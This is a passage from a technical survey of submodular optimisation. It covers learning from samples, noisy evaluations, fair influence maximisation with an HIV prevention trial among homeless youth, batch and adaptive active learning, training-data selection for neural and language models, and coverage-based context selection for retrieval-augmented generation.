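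Now the charity can choose 100 seeds. Placing them all in the unusual town would reach 10,000 people, but the charity can't tell from the records which town that is. If each town is equally likely to be the unusual one, the most the charity can reach on average is 1,900 people, which it can do by placing ten seeds in every town. The learner's predictions only have to be accurate for campaigns like the past ones, and the best campaign is unlike any of them.

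The theorem also holds for records of larger campaigns, which might be expected to expose the unusual town. Balkanski and colleagues add "masking" items to the list. A large sample contains enough of these to reach everyone the other seeds could reach, so the unusual town again can't be identified from the total. Choosing only masking items doesn't solve the problem, because a set of k of them reaches few people.

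The charity could get around this limit by designing its own campaigns, such as one with two seeds in a single town. Keeping better records may also help. In *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2020) study samples that show which targets a set reached, not just how many. They prove that a constant fraction of the optimum is then achievable under three assumptions about how the samples arise, but not if any one of those assumptions is dropped. Low curvature helps even when the samples show only totals. At a curvature of c, Balkanski and colleagues can guarantee almost (1 − c)² of the optimum, which is almost 25% at c = 0.5.

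### Values that are almost right

Even if we can evaluate any set, small errors in the values can prevent efficient methods from guaranteeing a near-optimal choice. Hassidim and Singer (2016), in *Submodular Optimization under Noise*, suppose that every reported value is within a small percentage of the truth. If the errors follow the worst possible pattern, no efficient method can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the optimum when choosing from n items, however small the percentage.

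Greedy selection tolerates small errors in each marginal gain, but a small percentage error in the value of a set can be large relative to the gain from adding one more seed. If the current seeds reach 10,000 people, a 1% error in that estimate is 100 people, which may be more than any further seed would add.

Random errors are less damaging. If each evaluation has a fresh error, as in a simulation, averaging repeated evaluations removes most of the error. Hassidim and Singer study the harder case where each set has its own random error, which stays the same however often the set is evaluated. Plain greedy selection fails here too, so they judge each candidate in many slightly different contexts. They set aside a small group H, add the candidate to the current selection together with each subset of H, and average the results. If H has ten members, this gives 1,024 evaluations with independent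 errors, so the average error is about 32 times smaller. The members of H take up some of the k places, but for large k this loses little value. When more than two items are chosen from a long enough list, versions of this approach come arbitrarily close to the usual 63%.

Errors in a map of a social network are unlikely to be independent in this way. If a model overstates the chance that each link passes on news by 5%, it overstates the chance that news travels along a chain of ten links by 63%. Balkanski and colleagues note that even when a model has every link strength almost right, the seeds that are best in the model may be a poor choice in the real network.

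### Who is left out

A seed set can reach many people in total and still miss a minority entirely. Greedy selection favours large, well-connected groups because their members add most to the total. In *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019) propose two ways to prevent this.

The first, maximin fairness, maximises the share reached in whichever group has the lowest share. This can direct most of the seeds to a very hard-to-reach group. The other rule, diversity constraints, requires the reach within each group to be at least what the group could achieve alone, using only its internal links and a share of the seeds proportional to its size. A group that makes up 20% of the population would have 20% of the seeds in this comparison. The chooser then maximises total reach among the seed sets that meet this requirement for every group.

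Neither maximin fairness nor diversity constraints give a submodular objective. Maximin fairness takes the lowest of several scores, as in placing sensors against an attacker. Under diversity constraints, a seed set has no value until every group gets what it is entitled to. Tsang and colleagues deal with both by setting a target for each group and gradually raising the probabilities of choosing different seeds, with more weight on groups that are far below their targets. If the targets are achievable and there are many more seeds than groups, every group gets close to 63% of its target.

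The price of fairness is the best possible total reach divided by the best total reach under the fairness rule, and it can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a network consists of an isolated pair of friends and a hub with 1,000 contacts, each link passes the information on 10% of the time, and only one person can be seeded. Seeding the hub reaches 101 people on average. If one member of the pair is a group of their own, maximin fairness requires seeding someone in the pair, which reaches 1.1 people on average.

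*Fairness in Influence Maximization through Randomization* (2020) points out that the price cannot exceed the number of people divided by the number of seeds, because the seeds always reach at least themselves. The paper also considers choosing the seeds by lottery. If there is one seed and two unconnected groups, any fixed choice leaves one group unreached, while a coin flip gives each group a chance of being reached.

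Tsang and colleagues measured a much lower price of fairness on four real networks of homeless young people, each with 60 to 70 members and 15 seeds. It was between 1.05 and 1.15 for the two rules, so total reach fell by about 5–13%. Greedy selection reached almost nobody in the smallest group by sexual orientation. Diversity constraints reduced the shortfalls from what groups were entitled to by about 55–65%. In simulated networks of 500 people, the price of maximin fairness between regions was higher, at above 1.4.

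More recent work has made fair selection faster. The method in *Efficient Approximation Algorithms for Fair Influence Maximization under Maximin Constraint* (2025) first picks good candidates within each group, where returns do diminish, and then chooses among them. On one network with 50 seeds, a version of it took 1.3 seconds, compared with more than an hour for a method based on linear programming, and had a slightly lower price of fairness. If the groups have no links between them, it guarantees nearly 63% of the best maximin value. For a version that works on any network, the guarantee is this figure divided by the number of groups, or about 13% for five groups.

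### A trial with homeless young people

*A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV Among Youth* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021) reports a field trial of influence maximisation. Between 2016 and 2018, the researchers recruited 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres for homeless young people in Los Angeles. In one arm, with 253 participants, an algorithm called CHANGE chose the peer leaders. In a second, with 209, the leaders were the people with the most friends at the centre. The third arm, with 251, received no intervention. Each centre hosted each of the three arms once, with recruitment six months apart, which made nine separate networks.

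In both intervention arms, about 20% of participants became leaders. They attended a four-hour training session and then short weekly meetings for seven weeks, and encouraged their friends to use condoms and get tested for HIV.

CHANGE assumes the independent cascade model but does not need a full map of the network or a known probability of passing on information. It works in three steps:

- It asks about 20% of the young people who their friends are. Half of those it interviews are random picks, and the other half are random friends of those picks, who tend to have more friends than average.
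- It looks for leaders who would do nearly as well as possible whatever the probability of passing on information turns out to be.
- It invites people in rounds, assuming that each has a 50% chance of turning up, and takes account of who has already attended.

The table shows the results at the start, after one month and after three months, among those who answered each survey.

| Outcome | CHANGE | Most friends | No intervention |
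|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom in the past month | 27%, 18%, 18% | 33%, 35%, 24% | 22%, 21%, 24% |
| Vaginal sex without a condom in the past month | 36%, 30%, 20% | 42%, 43%, 32% | 46%, 35%, 40% |
| HIV test in the past six months | 74%, 82%, 75% | 67%, 80%, 74% | 72%, 81%, 83% |
| Average score in an HIV knowledge quiz | 58%, 69%, 65% | 56%, 64%, 63% | 57%, 63%, 59% |

Rice and colleagues found that the odds of anal sex without a condom fell by 33% over time in the CHANGE arm relative to no intervention (95% confidence interval 5–54%). The corresponding fall in the popularity arm, 22%, was not statistically significant. For vaginal sex without a condom, the relative improvement in the CHANGE arm was just short of significance. HIV testing improved no more in either intervention arm than without the intervention. Knowledge rose significantly among the leaders, but neither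 intervention had a clear additional effect on the other participants' knowledge.

Rice and colleagues conclude that CHANGE selects better leaders than popularity does, but the evidence is weak. A comparison with no intervention tests the training and the choice of leaders together, so only a comparison between the two intervention arms can isolate the algorithm's effect. The rate of anal sex without a condom fell faster in the CHANGE arm, and the difference at one month was significant (p = 0.04), but the comparison was post hoc. By three months, the rate had fallen by nine percentage points in both arms. Rice and colleagues argue that the faster fall still matters, because it prevents infections sooner and many young people leave the centres within months.

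Attrition makes the arms harder to compare, because only 415 of the 713 participants completed the three-month survey. About 61% of the CHANGE arm answered the questions on sexual behaviour, compared with 52% of the popularity arm. If the people who left behaved differently from those who stayed, attrition could explain some of the differences between the arms. All the outcomes were also self-reported.

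The trial did not assign participants to arms at random, and the arms differed at the start in sex, sexual orientation and housing. Rice and colleagues adjusted for these differences but could not rule out other differences. They explain that randomising individuals would not have worked, because the leaders were supposed to influence everyone around them. For the same reason, the 713 participants' outcomes are not independent. Each arm had only three networks, so one unusual group of friends could have considerably affected that arm's results.

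The trial also did not test the spread model directly. CHANGE maximises the number of people who receive information, and the closest measure of this, a knowledge quiz, showed no clear benefit among people other than the leaders. The clearest change was in behaviour, which may depend on seeing several friends change first. It is easier to establish that CHANGE requires less surveying, since it involves asking only one in five people about their friends, while choosing the most popular people requires asking everyone.

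## Choosing examples to label and to train on

A hospital that wants software to read brain scans may have 100,000 scans but only enough money for specialists to label 500. It may then have to choose which labelled scans to train on, because training a model on all of them can take more computing time than it has. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats both choices as versions of one problem, which is to pick a limited set of examples to represent the rest. A random sample is the obvious alternative and is easy to choose, but Bilmes points out that it can miss rare cases.

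### Which labels to buy

Someone choosing which examples to label can only estimate how much each label would improve the model, because the labels aren't known yet. A simple approach, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples whose labels the current model predicts with the least confidence. But labelling some of these examples improves the model little. For instance, a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 stays ambiguous however much the model is trained.

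A score called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) avoids this problem. It needs a model with a probability distribution over its parameters rather than a single setting. We can think of such a model as a crowd of classifiers that all fit the labels so far. An image's BALD score is the mutual information between its label and the parameters:

H(label) − the average of H(label | parameters)

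The score is high when the classifiers in the crowd are each confident but disagree. For the scrawl, both terms are high and nearly cancel, so the score is low.

Labellers usually work in batches, because retraining the model after every label takes too long. The usual method was to take the images with the highest BALD scores. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) showed that this can work worse than choosing at random, because it picks near-duplicates.

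Suppose four classifiers fit the existing labels equally well. From the label of image 1, we would learn whether the right classifier is in the first pair or the second, which is one bit of information. The collection also contains a near-copy of image 1. The label of image 2 would separate the odd-numbered classifiers from the even-numbered ones, but labellers get such images wrong 10% of the time, so it provides only 0.53 bits. If we score each image separately and pick the top two, we choose image 1 and its copy, whose scores add up to 2 bits. But their labels together provide only one bit, while the labels of images 1 and 2 would provide 1.53.

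BatchBALD scores a batch by how much information its labels jointly provide about the model's parameters. In the model, labels are independent once the parameters are known, just as two medical tests with unrelated errors are independent once the disease is known. As with the tests, this makes the joint information monotone and submodular, so greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the maximum possible for a batch of that size.

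Kirsch and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they repeated every image three times with slight random noise, BALD in batches of ten did worse than random choice, while BatchBALD performed well despite the repetition. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy and BALD needed 250. On a harder set with 47 kinds of letters and digits, BALD did no better than random choice, but BatchBALD did better than both. The reduction in labels was proportionally smaller on CINIC-10, a set of photographs, where BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels instead of 1,330.

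The joint score takes a lot of computation. A batch of ten digits has ten billion possible combinations of labels, so Kirsch and colleagues calculate the score exactly for about the first four images and then switch to sampling. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proposes a faster approximation for large batches. Kirsch and colleagues also warn that BatchBALD works poorly if some classes are much more common than others in the data the model will be used on, because it selects examples to improve the model on every class, including those that hardly affect accuracy.

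### When each answer guides the next question

Choosing a batch means making several choices before any answer arrives. A doctor can instead wait for each test result before ordering the next test. This requires a policy, a rule for what to do next after every possible series of results. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) extended diminishing returns to such policies.

Let ψ stand for the answers so far, and let Δ(x | ψ) be the expected rise in value from picking x next, given those answers. The value function is adaptive monotone if Δ(x | ψ) is never negative. It is adaptive submodular if

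Δ(x | ψ) ≥ Δ(x | ψ′)

whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. In other words, further answers never raise an item's expected gain. Whether this holds depends on the probabilities of the answers as well as on the value function.

If both conditions hold, the greedy policy, which always picks the item with the largest expected gain, achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e of the value of the best policy with the same number of picks. This is a demanding comparison because the best policy can also react to answers. Lazy evaluation still works, since an item's old expected gain remains an upper bound on its current one, and it made the greedy policy roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor problems.

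Suppose a patient has one of four diseases, A, B, C or D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Three error-free tests are available. The value of a set of results is the total probability of the diseases they rule out. For a given test, let a be the total probability of the remaining diseases that would give a positive result, and b the total for a negative result. A positive result has probability a/(a + b) and rules out diseases with total probability b. A negative result has probability b/(a + b) and rules out diseases with total probability a. The expected gain is 2ab/(a + b). This rises with both a and b, and further results can only remove diseases from either group, so the function is adaptive submodular.

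| Test | Positive for | Gain at the start | Gain if X is positive | Gain if X is negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A and D | 0.50 | – | – |
| Y | A | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Z | B | 0.42 | 0 | 0.24 |

The greedy policy starts with X. If X is positive, it uses Y to distinguish A from D, and otherwise it uses Z to distinguish B from C. It therefore always finds the disease with two tests. No pair of tests chosen in advance can do this, because X and Y together can't distinguish B from C, X and Z can't distinguish A from D, and Y and Z can't distinguish C from D.

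If the aim is to minimise the average number of tests, the greedy policy is slightly worse than the best one. Running Y, then Z, then X, and stopping as soon as the disease is clear takes 1.9 tests on average. The greedy policy's average is guaranteed to be at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible average, where p is the probability of the rarest disease. Here that factor is 3.3.

### When only the treatment matters

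Doctors often need to know only which treatment to give, and several diseases may call for the same one. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) shows that a greedy policy, which picks the test expected to rule out the most diseases, can waste most of its tests in this situation. Suppose there are 100 equally likely diseases, each with its own test, and the first 99 share a treatment. Testing for the hundredth is enough to choose the treatment. But every test is expected to rule out the same number of diseases, so the greedy policy may leave that one until last and use about 50 tests on average.

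A natural fix is to choose the test that provides the most information about the treatment. This solves the example above, but it can fail just as badly when tests are complements. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely diseases and two markers, each present or absent, with 250 diseases for each of the four combinations. The patient needs one treatment if the markers match (both present or both absent) and another if they differ. Testing both markers determines the treatment, but testing only one leaves the odds at 50:50. Neither test, taken first, provides any information about the treatment, like one coin in the exclusive-or example.

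If each disease also has its own test, that test provides a little information, because it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling the treatment. The greedy policy therefore starts testing for single diseases. If ties are broken unluckily, it rules out diseases in a way that keeps the two groups with matching markers equally large, so it never comes to prefer the marker tests. It then needs about 375 tests on average instead of two. Golovin and colleagues prove that the greedy information policy can need more tests than the best policy by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of diseases n (as n/log n), which they also attribute to complements.

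Their solution is to draw an edge between every two diseases that need different treatments. A test result cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two diseases. Once every edge is cut, all the remaining diseases have the same treatment. An edge's weight is the product of the two diseases' probabilities, and the greedy policy picks the test that cuts the most weight on average.

The marker example has 500 × 500 = 250,000 edges of equal weight. Testing one marker cuts three quarters of these, because it leaves 250 diseases for each treatment and therefore 62,500 edges. A test for a single disease cuts only about 750 edges on average. The greedy policy now tests one marker and then the other. The objective rewards the first marker test for separating pairs of diseases, even though the test doesn't change the odds between the treatments.

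Golovin and colleagues prove that the weight of the cut edges is adaptive monotone and adaptive submodular. The greedy policy's average cost is therefore at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best policy, where p is again the probability of the rarest disease. For 1,000 equally likely diseases, the bound is about 15 times the best policy's average cost.

*Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) restates the objective for labelling, with possible classifiers in place of diseases and labels in place of test results. Golovin and colleagues handle mistaken test results by treating each combination of a disease and a possible pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis, and drawing no edges between hypotheses that share a disease. But *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that if the tests are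 noisy enough, some edges may remain even after every test, so the policy can no longer guarantee that it will identify the disease with certainty.

### Which examples to train on

Once the labels are known, we can look for a small training set that works almost as well as the full one. This problem has a neat solution for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give a new item the label of the most similar stored example. These classifiers have to store their training examples and search through them for every new item, so a smaller set saves memory and time.

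Wei, Iyer and Bilmes (2015), in *Submodularity in Data Subset Selection and Active Learning*, connected this choice to submodularity, and Wei (2016), in *Submodular Optimization and Data Processing*, gives the full derivation. The aim is to choose a set S that makes the whole training set as probable as possible:

1. Assume that the probability of example i, given its label, depends only on the nearest example in S with the same label, and is proportional to e^(−D), where D is the squared distance between them.
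2. The logarithm of this probability is a constant minus D.
3. Define the similarity w(i, j) as d minus the squared distance between i and j, where d is the largest squared distance between any two examples. Similarities are then never negative, and the logarithm is a constant plus the largest w(i, j) among the examples j in S that share i's label.
4. Adding this up over all training examples gives a constant plus one facility-location function for each class.

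The full log-likelihood also includes a term that depends on how common each label is in S. Wei makes this term constant by fixing the size of S and requiring the same class proportions as in the full data. This constraint is a partition matroid, for which greedy selection guarantees only half of the optimum in general. But here an example's gain doesn't depend on which examples are chosen from other classes, so the 63% guarantee applies within each class and therefore to the total.

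The guarantee applies to similarity rather than distance, so a subset that meets it can have a much larger average squared distance than the best subset. If d is 100 and the best subset has an average squared distance of 1, its average similarity is 99. A subset with 63% of that similarity could have an average squared distance of 37.

Wei also used these functions to choose which examples to label. In each round, the method keeps the examples on which the current model is least certain, predicts their labels, and selects a representative batch of them to label. One test used 18,774 newsgroup articles, keeping 4,000 uncertain candidates and labelling 100 of them in each round. Wei reports that the method clearly outperformed existing methods, including uncertainty sampling, with several kinds of classifier.

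### Matching the gradient

Most models learn by adjusting their parameters in small steps. Each example has a gradient, which describes how the model's error on that example changes as the parameters change, and the sum of the gradients determines the direction of the step. *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models* (Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec, 2019) presents CRAIG, a method that looks for a few examples whose gradients can substitute for those of all the others.

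CRAIG assigns every example to a representative, the chosen example with the most similar gradient, and weights each representative by the number of examples assigned to it. The weighted sum of the representatives' gradients then differs from the total gradient by at most the sum of the distances between each example's gradient and its representative's. Suppose a model has one parameter and five examples with gradients 2, 3, 4, 10 and 11, which add up to 30. If CRAIG chooses 3 and 10, with weights 3 and 2, the estimate is 29. The error is 1, but the bound is 3 because it includes the errors for 2 and 4, which cancel in the total. Minimising the bound is equivalent to maximising a facility-location function, with similarity equal to a constant minus distance.

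Gradients also depend on the current parameters. Suppose a model predicts y as w times x and is trained on squared error, starting from w = 0. The examples (x = 1, y = 2) and (x = 2, y = 1) both start with a gradient of −4, so they look like duplicates. At w = 1, their gradients are −2 and 4, so they move w in opposite directions. CRAIG therefore compares two examples by the largest distance between their gradients over all allowed parameters. For models such as logistic regression, it can bound this distance from the inputs alone and choose the subset once, before training. If the loss is smooth and its curvature is at least μ, training on a subset with a gradient error of at most ε ends within 2ε/μ of the best parameters.

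In logistic regression experiments on a dataset of 581,012 examples, training on a 10% subset chosen by CRAIG reached about the same loss and test error as training on the full data, roughly three times faster. A random 10% did not reduce the training loss as much. For neural networks, no useful bound holds throughout training, so CRAIG must choose a new subset every few passes. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it outperformed random subsets of the same size, and its advantage was larger when the subsets were small and changed often. The network was ResNet-20, which is tiny by current standards.

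### Fine-tuning language models

Developers teach a general language model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it, or training it further on requests paired with good answers. Like CRAIG, recent methods for selecting this data choose examples by a score that takes much less computation than the finished model's accuracy, but they rarely maximise a submodular function directly.

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) selected 8,192 examples for instruction tuning and achieved a lower test loss than random selection. The improvement was sometimes as large as that from doubling the number of examples. Unlike ToV, *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* (2025) uses submodular functions. It chose half of each batch of 16 examples while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and outperformed methods that pick examples with high losses or large gradients.

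In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), Llama3.1-8B and Mistral models trained on a selected 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it on nearly every evaluation. This is weaker evidence for the selection method than it seems, because a random subset can also beat the full data. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) reports one set of results where this happened, from fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on examples from COT, a pool of instruction data, and testing it on questions in several languages (TyDiQA), multiple-choice exams (MMLU) and hard reasoning problems (BBH).

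| Training data | TyDiQA | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 56.2 | 48.6 |
| Full pool | 47.5 | 53.3 | 43.1 |
| Random subset | 51.4 | 54.3 | 46.2 |
| LESS subset | 62.6 | 55.2 | 48.1 |
| ToV subset | 55.6 | 54.9 | 47.4 |
| TACS subset | 62.1 | 55.6 | 46.1 |

LESS selects examples whose gradients resemble those of sample questions from the target task, and TACS is the study's own method. On TyDiQA, both beat the random subset by more than ten points. On the other two tests, every model did worse after fine-tuning than before, so the best choice from this pool would have been no examples. Adding examples can therefore reduce accuracy, even though the objectives in this section are monotone.

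In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples, chosen from the Tulu V2 pool for their similarity to sample questions from one of five target tasks. Selection usually beat random choice at the smallest budgets. As the budget grew, the advantage shrank, and random subsets often matched or beat many popular methods. LESS was clearly the best similarity measure on three of the five tasks, but with a different pool, simpler measures matched or beat it on accuracy.

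The experiment also compared ways of choosing examples once the similarities are known. One method scores every example by its similarity to the closest sample question and takes the highest-scoring examples. It did consistently worse than the others on three tasks, probably because the examples it chose were similar to only some of the questions, much as BALD picks near-duplicates. Going through the sample questions in turn and picking the most similar remaining example for each worked best at small budgets.

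*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five methods that select examples by difficulty and found that random choice was always competitive and often the best. Fine-tuning on half of the data gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of it. The data evidently contained a lot of repetition, but choosing half at random was enough to take advantage of that.

These comparisons hold the number of training examples equal, which favours the selection methods because choosing at random takes almost no computation. LESS computes a gradient for every example in the pool, including those it rejects. TACS needs 69% less computation for selection than LESS, and Nayak and colleagues found that a model with only 135 million parameters can choose examples for much larger ones. If selection still takes as much computation as training on several thousand extra examples, it should be compared with a random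 subset that is larger by that number.

### Good coverage, poor accuracy

Greedy selection's guarantee applies to the proxy objective, whether that is the similarity covered, the gradient matched or the information gained about the parameters. It does not extend to the trained model's accuracy, which may not have diminishing returns.

Examples can be complements. Suppose half of all emails are spam. A filter with no training examples can only guess, and is right half the time. If it sees only one spam email, it may label everything as spam and still be right half the time, and the same goes for one ordinary email. With both, it can start to tell them apart. Neither example improves accuracy alone, but the pair can, so the submodularity ratio of accuracy is 0. Requiring examples from every class solves this case, but a designer may not know about subtler combinations, such as examples that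 teach two skills a model needs together to solve a problem.

When labels are wrong, a choice that scores well on the proxy can be a bad one. Suppose we add a mislabelled sixth example, with a gradient of −20, to the five examples with gradients 2, 3, 4, 10 and 11. If CRAIG has already chosen 3, adding −20 reduces the total distance by 23, while adding 10 or 11 reduces it by 14. CRAIG therefore picks the mislabelled example next. This is the right choice if the aim is to reproduce the gradient of the full data, including its errors.

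*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) explains that this happens because a chosen example represents itself perfectly, so the most isolated examples gain the most from being chosen. The study's remedy is to count only how well an example represents others. This only sets each example's similarity to itself to zero, so the result is still a facility-location function and greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee. In the study's experiments, this version worked better than the original but not as well as another objective based on estimated risk. When two proxies have the same guarantee, it is little help in predicting which will produce the more accurate model.

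The measure of similarity matters as much as the objective. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses facility location with a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as distance grows, at a rate the user sets. If it falls too fast, every example resembles only itself, so all sets of the same size have nearly the same value. If it falls too slowly, any single example seems to cover the whole collection. In both cases, greedy selection keeps its full guarantee but does no better than an arbitrary choice. Training can also change which examples a network treats as similar, so a set that covered the data well at the start may leave gaps later.

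To measure how well similarity predicts results, Nayak and colleagues sorted the pool into ten groups by distance from the sample questions and fine-tuned a model on 500 examples from each. With LESS, closer groups reliably gave a lower loss on the sample questions. With the two measures that need less compute, which compare texts by a language model's internal states or by a separate text encoder, distance hardly predicted the loss, and the farthest group sometimes gave the lowest. A lower loss also did not ensure better answers. Training on the closest group according to the text encoder gave a much higher loss than training on the closest group according to LESS, but better scores on four of the five tasks.

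## Choosing what a language model reads

A language model can answer questions about documents outside its training data if a program includes the right text in its input. In this method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search engine finds passages that may be relevant, a selection step chooses which ones to pass on, and the model answers from those. The selection step has a budget of tokens (words or parts of words), because a model can read only a limited amount of text and each token costs money and adds processing time.

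Many systems fill the budget with the passages most similar to the question, and these passages tend to repeat one another. *Covering the Unseen* (Zhang, Jia and Zhu, 2026) reports that the top five passages for questions from two standard collections had an average similarity to one another of 0.82, where 1 would mean that the search engine could not tell them apart. Repeated content adds nothing to a coverage function, so coverage functions seem well suited to choosing passages. However, better coverage does not always improve the answers a language model gives after reading them.

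### Summaries made of existing sentences

The approach comes from extractive summarisation, in which a program summarises documents by picking sentences from them. The sentences are the ground set, each costs its length in words, and the summary has a word limit. Hui Lin and Jeff Bilmes treated this as submodular optimisation under a budget in 2010, with an objective that subtracted a penalty for redundancy and so was not monotone. A year later, Lin and Bilmes (2011), in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization*, replaced the penalty with a reward for diversity:

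F(S) = L(S) + λR(S)

L measures how well the summary S covers the documents, R measures its diversity, and λ sets the balance between them. Let C(i, S) be the total similarity between sentence i and the sentences in S, and let V be the set of all sentences. Then

L(S) = the sum, over all sentences i, of min(C(i, S), α × C(i, V))

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets a cap on how much coverage of each sentence counts. Suppose a sentence about flood damage has a cap of 3, and three candidates each have a similarity of 2 to it. The first candidate chosen adds 2 to its coverage, the next adds 1, and the last adds nothing, which leaves room for other topics. L is monotone and submodular because it adds up capped sums of non-negative similarities.

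For the diversity term, the program sorts the sentences into clusters and gives each one a reward for its importance:

R(S) = the sum, over all clusters, of the square root of the total reward of the chosen sentences in that cluster

In Lin and Bilmes's example, R is the sum of the square roots of each cluster's total reward, and the summary already contains a sentence with a reward of 4. Adding a sentence with a reward of 9 from the same cluster raises R by √13 − 2, or about 1.6. Adding a sentence with a reward of 4 from a new cluster raises R by 2, so greedy selection picks that sentence. R is monotone and submodular because the square root is increasing and concave.

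An older rule, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks the sentence with the best balance of relevance to a query and dissimilarity to the closest sentence already chosen. Its gains shrink as the summary grows, but they can become negative, so the guarantee for monotone functions does not apply. Lin and Bilmes analyse MMR as if its gains came from a set function, but in general no set function has these gains, because their total can depend on the order in which sentences are picked. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 between sentences a and b, 0.2 between b and c, and 0.1 between a and c. The penalties add up to 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 if the order is a, b, c, and to 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 if it is a, c, b.

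Lin and Bilmes's objective beat the best earlier results on test collections from four years of a summarisation contest. Summarisation suits the theory unusually well because ROUGE-N, the standard score for a summary, is itself monotone and submodular. It counts how many short word sequences from human-written summaries also appear in the program's summary, counting each sequence at most as often as the human summary contains it, so it is another sum of capped counts. The program can't optimise ROUGE-N directly because it doesn't have the human summaries, but the objective it does optimise is also monotone and submodular. When a language model reads the selected text and writes an answer, the score for that answer may have neither property.

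### Packing 160 tokens

Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, applied Lin and Bilmes's approach to RAG. The main test used 500 questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which answering a question usually requires facts from two Wikipedia articles. The budget was 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words, and the model that answered was Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024. The program splits the retrieved passages into snippets and scores a set of snippets by a weighted sum of four terms:

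- Relevance adds up a fixed score for each snippet, based on the words it shares with the question. It has a weight of 1.
- Query coverage counts the different content words of the question that appear in at least one chosen snippet. It has a weight of 0.5.
- Representativeness is Lin and Bilmes's capped coverage, applied to the retrieved snippets. It has a weight of 0.4.
- Diversity takes the square root of the total relevance chosen from each document and adds up the results. It has a weight of 0.3.

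All four terms are monotone and submodular, so their weighted sum is too. The program greedily selects snippets by gain per token, but returns the best single snippet if that scores higher. Bala also limits the number of snippets, and uses the algorithm for its practical behaviour rather than a guarantee.

The table shows averages over three runs. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well the words of the model's answer match those of the correct answer.

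| Selection method | F1 | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Compression with LLMLingua-2 | 0.326 | 130 |
| Most relevant first | 0.400 | 151 |
| MMR | 0.410 | 152 |
| Hand-tuned heuristic | 0.429 | 152 |
| Submodular objective | 0.451 | 146 |

The submodular objective beat plain packing, which adds the most relevant passages first, by 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.072). It also did better with two other small models, with Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and at budgets from 96 to 224 tokens. LLMLingua-2, which shortens passages by deleting words, did worst because it often deleted part of the answer.

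Bala argues that these results depend on whether the answer reaches the model. Developers usually judge a search engine by its recall, the share of the needed documents that it finds. When the search had found all the evidence, packing still dropped the answer in 27% of cases. F1 averaged 0.20 in those cases and 0.61 when the answer was kept. In a minority of the 27%, the context gave the answer in other words, which Bala's check for exact wording missed. Recall alone explained 8.5% of the variation in F1, and adding whether the answer was in the context raised this to 25.7%.

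A function that equals 1 if the context contains the answer and 0 otherwise is itself a coverage function, with the answer as its only target. The program can't maximise this function directly because it doesn't have the answer, so it uses the four terms as a proxy.

The comparison with the hand-tuned heuristic is much closer. The heuristic favours snippets that contain new words from the question and come from new documents, so it roughly imitates the query coverage and diversity terms. Bala compared the two methods in 14 settings, varying the question collection, budget and model, and found no statistically significant difference in 12 of them. The submodular objective won in the setting shown in the table, and the heuristic won by 0.029 with a 14-billion-parameter model. As Bala notes, one win in 14 comparisons is about what chance would produce. The formal objective therefore probably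 offers little to a developer who already has a good rule for avoiding repetition, and more to one who simply packs the most relevant text first.

The advantage over plain packing also disappeared on some collections. On MuSiQue, whose questions can require longer chains of facts, the search found all the evidence for only 18% of questions, so the packer often had no complete set of evidence to choose. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the objective selected more of the needed documents than the heuristic did, but the context did not contain the answer more often and F1 did not improve.

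### Covering more facts without a fuller answer

HotpotQA answers are usually a few words long. For questions that need a report of several paragraphs, coverage seems even more appropriate, because a complete answer has to include many separate facts. Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, built a system for such questions. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the question into ten subquestions.
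2. A search engine finds 100 candidate documents, and a second model ranks them.
3. A third model estimates, for every document and subquestion, whether the document answers the subquestion. This produces a coverage matrix, much like a table of which document states which fact.
4. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the document that answers the most subquestions not yet covered, until it has ten. It uses the ranking from step 2 to break ties, and to fill the remaining places once no document covers anything new.

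The 63% guarantee applies to the number of subquestions covered according to the estimated matrix, not to the true number.

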